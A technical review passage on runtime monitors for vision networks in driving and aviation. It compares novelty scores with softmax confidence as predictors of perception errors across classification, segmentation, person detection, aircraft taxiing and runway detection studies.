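Several studies have measured how well results on altered images carry over to images that nobody altered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Better classifiers tend to do better everywhere, so they measured only the part of a classifier's accuracy that this tendency doesn't explain:

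ρ = (accuracy on the shifted images) − β(accuracy on the standard images)

Here β is the trend among ordinary classifiers. If classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard images usually reach 68% on the shifted ones, a classifier that scores 80% and 71% has ρ = 3 points. Taori and colleagues computed ρ for corrupted images and for ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two ρ values was only 0.24. The correlation between ρ for adversarial images and ρ for ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

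Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a set of street images, and tested them on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They used corruption severity 3 throughout, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. Average performance on the corrupted images correlated with performance on ACDC at 0.759.

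That average covers very different results for individual conditions:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, although the two look different to a person. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues consider corruptions a reliable substitute overall, but they compared raw performance without subtracting the trend that Taori and colleagues removed. Part of the 0.759 may therefore reflect only that better networks do better on both kinds of image. For taxiing, the low figures for fog and night matter more than the average.

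The way real cameras respond to dim light may explain some of the gap. A camera with automatic exposure keeps its shutter open longer or raises its sensitivity, which adds motion blur or noise that darkening a daytime image does not. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) studied such effects by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and taking 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lights on or off and many camera settings. ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures, 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure and 80.1% of those taken with the best manual settings.

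Training on heavily altered images, a common remedy, raised accuracy on images with standard corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding photographs from the same set-up to otherwise plain training data raised accuracy on new photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%.

Baek and colleagues also tested five novelty scores on the photographs. The scores covered the whole range between ordinary ImageNet pictures and foreign images, so treating all the photographs as familiar or all of them as novel would have produced many detection errors. The researchers then measured how well each score separated photographs that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the five, did better than ViM, one of the newest. ViM was the best at detecting foreign images, so an engineer who chose a monitor by that test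 would have picked one of the worst for predicting classifier errors. The experiment is also partly artificial, because a flat screen doesn't reflect light or cast shadows as real objects do.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares how well monitors detect synthetic and real bad weather. Each monitor fits a density model to the features that a large pretrained vision network extracts from clear-weather street images. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and they counted every bad-weather image as novel, whether or not a perception network would have failed on it. One of the best monitors, a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO features, detected every image with synthetic rain but missed 35% of the real rain images in ACDC. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic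 rain appears as drops on the lens, whereas the real images show rain only in the surroundings.

The same monitor detected all images with heavy synthetic fog but missed 36% of those with light fog, so its measured performance can depend heavily on the fog density chosen for the test. Synthetic weather was not always easier to detect than real weather. A monitor built on another network, CLIP, missed 67% of the images with light synthetic fog but only 3% of those with real snow.

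## Familiar images with errors and novel images without: results from classifiers and object detectors

Image classification is the easiest setting for checking how often novelty and error coincide, because public datasets contain thousands of labelled images. Guérin and colleagues used such datasets to measure how well a perfect novelty detector could predict the errors of real networks.

### A simulated perfect detector

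They used three collections as familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and the house numbers. They paired each with nine novel sets: three collections of foreign images, three corruptions (brightening by a factor of 3, blur and coarse pixels) and three adversarial attacks. They tested two types of classifier on each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 test cases.

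Nobody can build a perfect novelty detector, but Guérin and colleagues could simulate one on test data because they knew which set each image came from. The simulated detector flagged every novel image and no familiar ones. The researchers then counted how many of the classifier's errors it had flagged.

When the novel images came from foreign classes, the median recall over 18 cases was below 0.93, so in at least half of the cases the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Its precision was always 1, because a classifier cannot be right about a class it doesn't have. Recall and precision were both lower for corruptions and adversarial attacks. Precision dropped because the classifiers still got many of the altered images right.

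The accuracy figures for their CIFAR-10 classifier show where such numbers come from. The classifier gets 6.3% of the original images wrong and 44.8% of those brightened by a factor of 3. In a test set with 10,000 of each, the perfect detector catches 4,480 of 5,110 errors (88%), and 55% of its alarms are false. If the novel half is foreign images, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors (94%) with no false alarms. If foreign images made up only 2% of the test set, it would catch 24% of the errors.

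### Rankings that depend on the label

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, boxes around the activations, the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and the last two scores each combined with ReAct, which clips unusually large activations before the final layer. For each pair of monitors, they used a statistical test to check whether one consistently did better over the 54 cases. They ran the comparison twice, once with novelty as the label and once with classifier error as the label.

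The two comparisons gave different rankings. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for novel images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for errors. The box monitor needs no threshold, but every other monitor used the threshold with the best F1. An engineer would not know that threshold in advance, so the rankings might differ again in practice.

The same paper slightly improves the box monitor's recall by leaving out the training images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual procedure includes them. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tend to be outliers, which widen the boxes. Leaving such images out raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77. The average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although the test detected a slight, consistent loss. The change requires no new data or labels.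 For a taxiing network, the equivalent would be to leave out training frames whose perception error exceeds the bound.

### Softmax confidence against novelty scores

Novelty scores meant to catch errors should be compared with the classifier's own confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complained in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that researchers had developed the two kinds of score in separate fields with separate tests. Papers on novelty scores often gave catching errors as their purpose but tested only whether the scores detected novel images.

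Their benchmark tested the scores under the same conditions on six image collections, including animals photographed by automatic cameras and microscope slides of tissue. The tests covered familiar images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (such as an ape of a breed absent from training) and unknown classes. The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted images over all thresholds, so lower values are better.

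The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer, a type of network that the researchers had pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Wild animals, familiar | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with foreign images from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
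| CIFAR-100 with foreign images from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The softmax probability did better wherever the correct answer was among the classifier's classes. In the last three rows, the distance did better twice and worse once. The areas in those rows are high because the test sets contain so many foreign images. If half of the images are errors, even a perfect ranking would have an area of about 15%, because any threshold that accepts more than half of the images has to accept some errors.

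Jaeger and colleagues excluded the classifier's mistakes on familiar images from their tests with new classes, to focus those tests on the new classes. The tests therefore did not penalize a novelty score for accepting these mistakes, although accepting them would count against it in operation.

Across all the collections, a softmax score was best or close to best on familiar images, corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes. Specially trained scores did not generalise well. ConfidNet, for example, adds a part to the classifier that learns to predict the probability of the correct class. Its area was 14.3% with a convolutional network on the familiar animal photographs, compared with 6.2% for plain softmax.

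The choice of softmax variant can matter a great deal, however. One variant averages the output over 50 runs, each with random units of the network switched off. This helped the convolutional network on most collections, but it raised the transformer's area from 6.3% to 30.4% on tissue slides unlike those in the training data.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical problem that can make softmax look worse than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so many confident answers end up tied. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the transformer's answers, and switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. If a comparison uses 32-bit numbers, a novelty score's advantage over softmax may come from rounding.

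A likely reason softmax predicts errors well is that most mistakes on familiar images are confusions between known classes. A picture that could be a cat or a dog may lie at an ordinary distance from both class means, so a distance score does not flag it. The classifier splits its probability between the two classes, and the maximum softmax probability drops to about 0.5.

### Benchmarks since 2022

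Other benchmarks mostly support this result. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested scores on medical images like those in the training data, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat softmax. The scores did detect some errors, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) extended the comparison to newer scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained classifiers on four collections and sorted the foreign images into near, middle and far groups, using distances between features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Simple scores based on the output probabilities again detected mistakes on familiar images best, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

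On novel images, the best kind of score depended on the network and on how far the images were from the training data. With convolutional networks, scores that measure the margin between logits performed best on near images, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the distance grew. With transformers, the best scores were mainly those that measure how poorly a few principal directions reconstruct the features.

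They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new classifier without using any novel images. Their predictor produces a shortlist of scores based on how tightly each class's training features cluster around the class mean and how well the final layer's weights line up with those means. After training on one convolutional design, it worked on another, and its shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single fixed choice did.

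This figure favours the method because each shortlist is scored by its best member, which an engineer without labelled errors would have to guess. A longer shortlist can also never score worse than a shorter one it contains.

Two 2026 surveys of earlier work agree with the main result. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for detecting novel images generally did worse at detecting failures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that careful evaluations rarely found anything better than simple confidence scores for detecting failures. It also mentions a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting. Softmax confidence is therefore a strong baseline, but it may not be the best score on a new task.

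### The case for novelty scores

The argument for novelty detection is much stronger when foreign objects are common. Every correct alarm on a foreign object is also a correct error alarm for any classifier with the same classes, however accurate. An engineer could therefore install the monitor before the network is finished and keep it when the network changes.

Second, confidence comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check. Training constrains the logits only on images like the training images, so they may not be sensible on others. For example, an image with logits (2, 0, 0) has a top probability of 0.79. If the final layer is a plain weighted sum, an image whose features point in the same direction but are three times as large has logits (6, 0, 0) and a top probability of 0.995. The network is more confident because the second image is further from any training image.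 The Mahalanobis distance would rise sharply for the second image.

Such failures do happen, as when the digit classifier gave thousands of clothing pictures a probability above 0.95. In the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, novelty scores generally did best on foreign images that looked completely different from the training data. For the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with Tiny ImageNet, the largest logit had an area of 27.0%, compared with 32.1% for softmax. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, seems to carry information about novelty.

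Novelty scores also need no labelled errors, and some of them work for regression networks, which have no softmax probability.

The better choice of score depends on how many errors in operation involve foreign objects and how many involve familiar ones. There is good reason to use a novelty score in a car that often encounters objects outside its network's classes. When most errors are confusions among known classes, confidence performs better on the benchmarks. An engineer can also raise an alarm when either score crosses its alarm threshold, but this produces more false alarms.

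### Rejecting pixels in street scenes

Road scenes are a harder test than small pictures because a network can be right about some objects in an image and wrong about others. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied the Mahalanobis distance to individual pixels. They used three networks that assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. All three were trained on Cityscapes, whose images come mainly from German cities.

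The distance compares a pixel's 19 output values with those of correctly classified training pixels of the same predicted class. Henriksson and colleagues rejected the pixels with the largest distances, then measured risk (one minus the IoU on the remaining pixels) and coverage (the share of labelled pixels that remain). They set a hypothetical requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage.

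The table shows the results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes. The AUROC measures how well the distance separates correct from incorrect pixels.

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe) | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
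| BDD100K (United States) | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 57% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

The distance worked well where the network was accurate and was least useful where the network made the most errors. On the American and Israeli images, the monitor would have had to reject practically every pixel to meet the risk limit. Reaching 50% coverage would have required raising the limit to about 29%. The other two networks did worse, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.63 on the same images. In several cases, stricter rejection raised the risk for one of them because the monitor removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the incorrect ones.

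These figures are optimistic in that Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on every image, spread between the smallest and largest distance in that image. They describe this as infeasible during operation and use it to show the best the method can do. A fixed threshold from Cityscapes might do worse.

The test may be too harsh, because A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes and some of the errors counted on it may be differences in labelling. The cameras also differ, and some BDD100K images were not taken facing straight ahead, so the results can't separate the effect of the place from the effects of the camera and the labels. An engineer who moved the network to another car would still face all of these differences except the labels.

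### Does a flagged street image carry more risk?

Keser and colleagues score whole images instead of pixels. They claim that features from large pretrained networks detect novelty better than established scores do, and that the images flagged as novel are more likely to cause errors in the perception system.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. One study compared a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO features with seven scores computed inside a network that labels street scenes. On photographs with real obstacles on the road, the flow had an AUROC of 0.95. The best of the seven, GradNorm, reached 0.80, and the energy score reached 0.50, no better than chance. On images into which a program had inserted objects, the flow reached 0.99 and none of the seven exceeded 0.61. On dense synthetic fog and synthetic rain, GradNorm nearly matched the flow.

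To test the second claim, they ran three Cityscapes-trained networks on street scenes from India. They then measured the mean IoU over the classes, only on the images that the flow scored as most similar to Cityscapes.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
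| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The improvement is steady and appears in all three networks, although the flow had no access to any of them. Since all the Indian images are novel, the experiment also shows that the degree of novelty gives some information about error. A test that only labels images as familiar or novel cannot show this.

The score is a weak alarm, however. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50 network's IoU by less than 6 percentage points. If IoU were a simple average over images, which is only roughly true, the rejected images would have had about 42%, compared with 49% for the accepted ones. Most of the performance loss on Indian roads therefore remained in the images the monitor accepted. The experiment also didn't compare the score with the segmentation network's own confidence, which would be a serious competitor, judging by the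 classifier benchmarks.

### Predicting missed people

An object detector can miss a person entirely, which leaves no detection for a confidence score to apply to. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor for this kind of error. They count an image as unsafe if the detector misses at least one person in it, with the usual minimum IoU of 0.5.

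Their monitor takes two descriptions of the image. One consists of internal features of the detector, YOLOv8, and the other comes from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Additional layers combine the two and reduce the results to two vectors of 64 numbers each. The score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors:

s = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

Training on images labeled safe or unsafe raises s for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones. At runtime, a low s triggers the alarm.

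The training set contained 64,115 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The researchers held out a tenth of them to choose the threshold, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They tested the monitor on 2,693 other COCO photographs and on COCO-O, which contains six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

For comparison, they fitted three novelty scores to the detector's features using only safe training images, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

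| Monitor | AUROC for unsafe images, COCO | AUROC, COCO-O | People detected in accepted images, COCO | The same, COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.543 | 0.689 | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 0.533 | 0.662 | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| GRAM | 0.525 | 0.524 | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| Trained failure predictor | 0.929 | 0.803 | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty scores were close to chance. Zimmermann and colleagues expected this, because a model can fail on a familiar image that has nothing unusual in it. On COCO-O, whose images are very different from the training data, two of the three scores did clearly better than chance, and they beat the trained predictor on some kinds of image. On sketches, for example, the detector found 34.1% of the people in the images that ViM accepted and 29.5% in those that the predictor accepted.

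The comparison favours the trained predictor because it learned from labelled failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and include two fairer tests. A classifier trained on the same labels but with only the DINO features reached 69.1% on COCO. One with both sets of features and an ordinary output layer in place of the angle reached 83.7%, nearly as high as the full method's 84.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining the labels with the detector's own features, and little from the angle.

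The paper's conclusion gives a detection rate of 85% for novel images too, but in its results the detector found 34.2% of the people in the COCO-O images that the monitor accepted. In bad weather the monitor raised the share of people detected from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain than on ordinary photographs. The monitor used the same threshold throughout, set on ordinary photographs.

The number of people in each image may explain part of the result on COCO. The test photographs show four people on average. If the detector missed each person independently with a probability of 36%, it would miss someone in 36% of the images with one person and in 99% of those with ten. A monitor that only estimated the number of people could then predict misses quite well. The comparisons don't include such a baseline, or one that uses the detector's uncertain detections, which might also reveal a crowded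 or difficult scene.

The vehicle also has to run DINO alongside the detector, which adds a delay that Zimmermann and colleagues leave to future work. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video. The labels for training the monitor come from photographs on which YOLOv8 had trained, so YOLOv8's failures there may be fewer than on new images and different in kind. An engineer with enough labelled data could set some aside before training the detector, then train the monitor on the detector's mistakes on those images instead.

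## Results from aircraft taxiing and runway detection

A taxiing network makes some error on every frame, measured in metres and degrees, so testing a novelty monitor means checking whether its score rises with that error. Two experiments in the X-Plane flight simulator tested this, with very good results.

### A reconstruction-error monitor in changing weather

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone tested a complete system, with a perception network, a novelty score, a calibrated threshold and a fallback. The perception network is small and was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. It estimates a taxiing plane's distance from the centreline and its heading from 256 by 128 pixel greyscale images. The plane taxis at 5 m/s and has to stay within 6 m of the centreline. The error bound allows 1.3 m of cross-track error and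 7 degrees of heading error.

The novelty score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that has a code of 64 numbers and was trained on the same clear-morning images. When the monitor raises an alarm, the plane brakes to a stop. It stays stopped because the method has no way to return to normal operation.

Every run starts in clear weather, and two-thirds stay clear to the end. In the rest, a disturbance begins after 13 to 19 seconds and grows steadily to full strength over five seconds. The simulator picks one of seven kinds: darkness, motion blur, random noise, rain, rain with motion blur, snow on the ground, or falling snow with snow on the ground. Severity ranges from a slight change to almost no visibility.

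The researchers calibrated the threshold on 100 recorded runs, using the conformal method described earlier, then tested the monitor on 900 new runs from the same mix. The share of missed violations stayed below the guaranteed limit at every risk level they tried. False alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%. With a limit of 10%, the plane never left the runway. The researchers also calculated that more than 80% of the stopped planes would have failed without the alarm.

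The low false-alarm rate is impressive given how the threshold was set. About 33 of the 100 calibration runs should have had a disturbance, and some of these were probably too mild to cause a violation. With 20 to 39 violations to calibrate on, a 5% limit puts the threshold at the lowest score seen at any first violation. Runs without a violation still almost never reached it, so the scores of the two groups hardly overlapped. The same rule would have stopped nearly every run if it had used a score unrelated to violations.

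### Why worsening weather is a favourable test

In this experiment, heavier rain increases both the out-of-distribution score and the perception error. It makes the image look less like a clear morning, so the autoencoder reconstructs it badly. It also hides the markings that the perception network uses. The image has changed a great deal by the time the first violation occurs.

The runs without violations were also easy to recognise. About 600 of the 900 test runs had no disturbance, so their frames looked like the training images. There were probably few difficult runs, in which the image changes but the estimate stays within the bound. For example, if severity takes five equally likely levels and only the lowest is harmless, there would be about 60 such runs.

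The mix of conditions contains no hazard that leaves the image looking ordinary, such as the runway crossing where the retrained network of Fremont and colleagues failed. A single hazard of this kind could ruin the result. If the first violation in one calibration run had happened at a crossing in clear weather, its score would have been ordinary. At a 5% limit, the lowest violation score sets the threshold, so the monitor would have stopped the plane in most clear runs.

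The share of disturbed runs also matters. Even if the monitor raised no alarm in the 600 clear runs, that would only rule out false-alarm rates above about 0.5% per run, with 95% confidence. If a disturbance affected one run in 1,000 in operation, the monitor could still cause up to five unnecessary stops for every useful one.

The calibration and test runs came from the same mix of weather, as the guarantee requires. The experiment therefore confirms that the calibration works when its assumptions hold, but it does not test how the monitor performs in weather outside that mix.

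Sinha and colleagues note that the monitor sometimes stopped a plane that would have stayed on the runway, and they attribute this to the imperfect score. But a perfect error monitor would probably have made some of these stops too, because the bound allows only 1.3 m of error while the plane may stray up to 6 m. An error of 1.5 m for a few seconds would violate the bound without causing an accident. They treat the size of the bound as a design choice. A wider bound makes the controller more cautious in normal operation, because it has to plan for larger errors, and a narrower one triggers the fallback more often.

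### The curvature score on taxiing images

Sharma and colleagues tested their curvature score, SCOD, on a larger taxiing network with about 11 million weights. They trained the network on X-Plane images taken by a camera on the plane's wing at 9 am in clear weather. Their main test measured how well the score separated images from those conditions from images taken in cloudy weather, in the afternoon or in the evening.

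| Score | AUROC for new conditions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SCOD, whole network | 0.995 | 18.1 ms |
| SCOD, last 15% of the layers | 1.000 | 7.3 ms |
| Disagreement among five networks | 1.000 | 30.8 ms |
| KFAC Laplace (runs the network with many random sets of weights) | 0.994 | 106.8 ms |
| Local Ensembles (an earlier curvature method) | 0.842 | 13.9 ms |
| Constant score | 0.500 | 2.1 ms |

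SCOD did about as well as the five networks and took less time. But the images were labeled by time of day and weather, not by the network's errors, so the time and weather alone would have separated them just as well. The AUROC would be the same even if the network estimated the position perfectly in every image.

A second test, described in an appendix, does use the error. Sharma and colleagues collected images from the morning and afternoon of a clear day, and counted an image as out-of-distribution if the network's error on it exceeded 0.5. The error was a Mahalanobis distance over position and heading, so the threshold is not in metres. All the images were brightly lit, and the main difference was that some shadows appeared in the afternoon. They report that SCOD again had a very high AUROC, similar to that of the five networks and better than those of the other methods that need no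 retraining. They write that SCOD "almost perfectly characterizes" the conditions in which the network is competent.

This is much closer to what an error monitor has to do, but the test pools morning and afternoon images, and the network was trained only on morning images. A score that identifies afternoon images perfectly but gives no other information can still have a high AUROC. If half of the images are from the afternoon, and the error is large on 1% of morning images and 60% of afternoon images, the score's AUROC is 0.85. If the error is large on 95% of afternoon images, the AUROC is 0.97.

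A near-perfect result could mean either that the network failed on almost every afternoon image or that SCOD also ranked the afternoon images by their error. The second explanation would make SCOD a much more useful alarm, and computing the AUROC on the afternoon images alone would test it. The later comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because SCOD only loosely matched the states from which their plane left the runway.

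### Three monitors for a runway detector

The taxiing tests used conditions chosen to disturb the network. Dario and colleagues also tested monitors on uncorrupted images. Their detector draws a box around the runway in an image taken during a landing approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. By their strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

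They compared three monitors:

- The position monitor uses other sensors to check whether the plane is inside the approach path that the engineers specified, for example between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side.
- The image-statistics monitor raises an alarm when the brightness, saturation, entropy or edge density is unusual for the training images.
- The feature monitor draws boxes around the activations of the detector's last layer, using only training images on which the detector was right. It raises an alarm when the activations for a detected runway fall outside the boxes.

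Dario and colleagues report the safety gain and the availability cost. The other columns in the table below are arithmetic from their figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Images flagged | Errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Feature boxes | 0.040 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
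| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Flagging images at random would give a precision of about 20%. The image-statistics monitor did hardly better, catching 91 errors in about 422 flagged images, where random flagging would have caught about 85. The feature monitor caught almost as many errors (88) with only 234 alarms, where random flagging would have caught about 47.

The image-statistics monitor flagged 19% of the test images. If its limits cut off 1% of the training images at each end of each statistic, the example value that Dario and colleagues give, the four statistics together would flag at most about 8% of the training images. The new runways and their surroundings therefore often looked unusual, but the detector performed about as well on the flagged images as on the others.

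The position monitor shows the same pattern. The researchers removed images taken outside the specified approach path before training the detector, so this monitor flags positions that the detector never saw. The monitor's precision was still only 22%.

The researchers note that the combined safety gain of the monitors is nearly the sum of their individual gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. Monitors that raise alarms at random would also show this if they seldom flagged the same images. The position and image-statistics monitors together flagged 34.9% of the images and had a safety gain of 0.074, while flagging the same share at random would give 0.070. For all three monitors, the gain was 0.097, and random alarms would give 0.082. Most of the combined gain therefore comes from rejecting more images.

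The strict standard for errors may explain part of this, because an image's brightness is unlikely to indicate that a box is slightly out of place. The image-statistics monitor is also simple, since Dario and colleagues chose it to illustrate the idea, and they mention that more complex methods exist.

### The same monitors on corrupted landing images

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the 2,212 test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. The table shows some of the 15 combinations. The percentages of flagged images and the precisions are again calculated from the researchers' results.

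| Corruption | Detector wrong | Flagged by image statistics | Precision of image statistics | Precision of feature boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 21% | 38% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 25% | 40% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 47% |
| Slight excess brightness | 28% | 81% | 29% | 44% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 36% |
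| Light noise | 32% | almost 100% | 32% | 25% |
| Medium noise | 60% | 100% | 60% | 20% |

The image-statistics monitor detects fog, brightness and noise very well. But within each kind of corruption, the images it flags contain about the same share of errors as the images it accepts. Its precision was never more than about one percentage point above the detector's failure rate in any of the 15 combinations. The two figures must be equal when the monitor flags every image, so the combinations where it flags only some images are more informative. In those, its precision was about the same as the failure rate or lower.

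The monitor also did not reliably rank types of corruption by how much they harmed the detector. Medium fog raised the detector's failure rate by only six percentage points, but the monitor flagged four times as many images as without fog. Medium frosted-glass blur nearly doubled the failure rate, but the monitor flagged no more images than without blur. On an equal mix of uncorrupted and medium-noise images, the monitor would have a precision of 54%, compared with an overall failure rate of 40%, even though it does no better than chance on the noisy images.

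The feature monitor kept its advantage in fog and excess brightness but did very badly in noise. At the medium noise level, 60% of all images led to errors, compared with only 20% of the images the monitor flagged, so flagging images at random would have been three times as precise. The monitor detected only 6% of the errors.

A likely reason is that this monitor checks activations only for the runways the detector reports. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, there are no activations to check and the monitor raises no alarm. Its alarms would then come mostly from images in which the detector still reported a runway, and those detections are more likely to be correct. Also raising an alarm when the detector finds no runway would fix this, at least during an approach, when the crew expects to see one.

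### Rejecting unusual images as a precaution

Dario and colleagues accept that the image-statistics monitor rejects many images on which the detector is right, because the monitor does not account for how robust the detector is. They defend this as a precaution, and consider a high rejection rate for abnormal images acceptable because corruptions like these are relatively rare in practice. They recommend running this monitor before the feature monitor, so that the feature monitor only receives images that look normal.

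If an engineer has tested a detector only in clear weather, an out-of-distribution alarm in fog means that the safety case does not cover the current image, even if the detector is right. For certification, this may be reason enough to stop using the detector's output.

But the argument applies only until someone tests the detector in fog. Dario and colleagues measured a failure rate of 24% in light fog, compared with 20% on ordinary images. An engineer can decide from these two rates whether the detector is good enough for light fog, and knowing that the training data contained no fog adds little.

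The rarity of corruption also does not justify the alarms on ordinary images. The monitor rejected 15% of all uncorrupted test images even though the detector was right about them. These alarms would probably cluster in certain landings, because consecutive images from one approach show the same runway and surroundings. The monitor might reject most of the images in an approach to an airport with unusually dark or bright ground, and almost none at other airports. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

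### Checking that the network has found the runway

A different kind of monitor checks whether the network has found the features it relies on, however unusual the image looks. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, propose such a check for a network that locates the four corners of a runway, from which a landing system can calculate the plane's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and an error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

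Valentin and colleagues' proposal responds to guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, which asks for monitoring of a network's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. Monitors for the first two already exist, and their four-step method is meant to monitor the third.

1. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one with 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm searches for 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, called atoms, so that a weighted sum of eight atoms closely reproduces the description of any patch.
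3. The researchers sort the atoms using images from four sources, which include a flight simulator and satellite maps. Atoms that are active about equally often in all four count as content. The rest count as style.
4. A simple classifier uses the atoms that are active in the parts of the image that matter most for locating the corners. It outputs the probability that the image contains what the network needs.

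The classifier computes

p = s( b + Σⱼ βⱼ aⱼ ), with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The constraints mean that the monitor distrusts an image by default, and each atom it finds can only raise its trust. If b were −3 and every weight were 1, for example, an image with two of the atoms would get a probability of 27% and one with four would get 73%.

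Valentin and colleagues found that the patches that most strongly activate the content atoms show runway edges, threshold markings and horizon lines. The style atoms responded to features such as the texture of one particular simulator. Content atoms accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, by a measure that combines how strongly each atom is active with its weight in the final layer. This share may be a poor guide to accuracy, however, because a version of the network trained from scratch had almost the same share (80%) but a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the original network.

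The classifier needed only 34 of the 512 atoms to reach an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those were content atoms. The positive examples were images cropped to keep the runway in view, and the negative ones were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The AUROC therefore measures how well the monitor detects that the runway is missing, not how well it predicts errors. Valentin and colleagues call an image without the necessary features "out-of-model-scope", whereas Guérin and colleagues use that term for any image on which the network is wrong.

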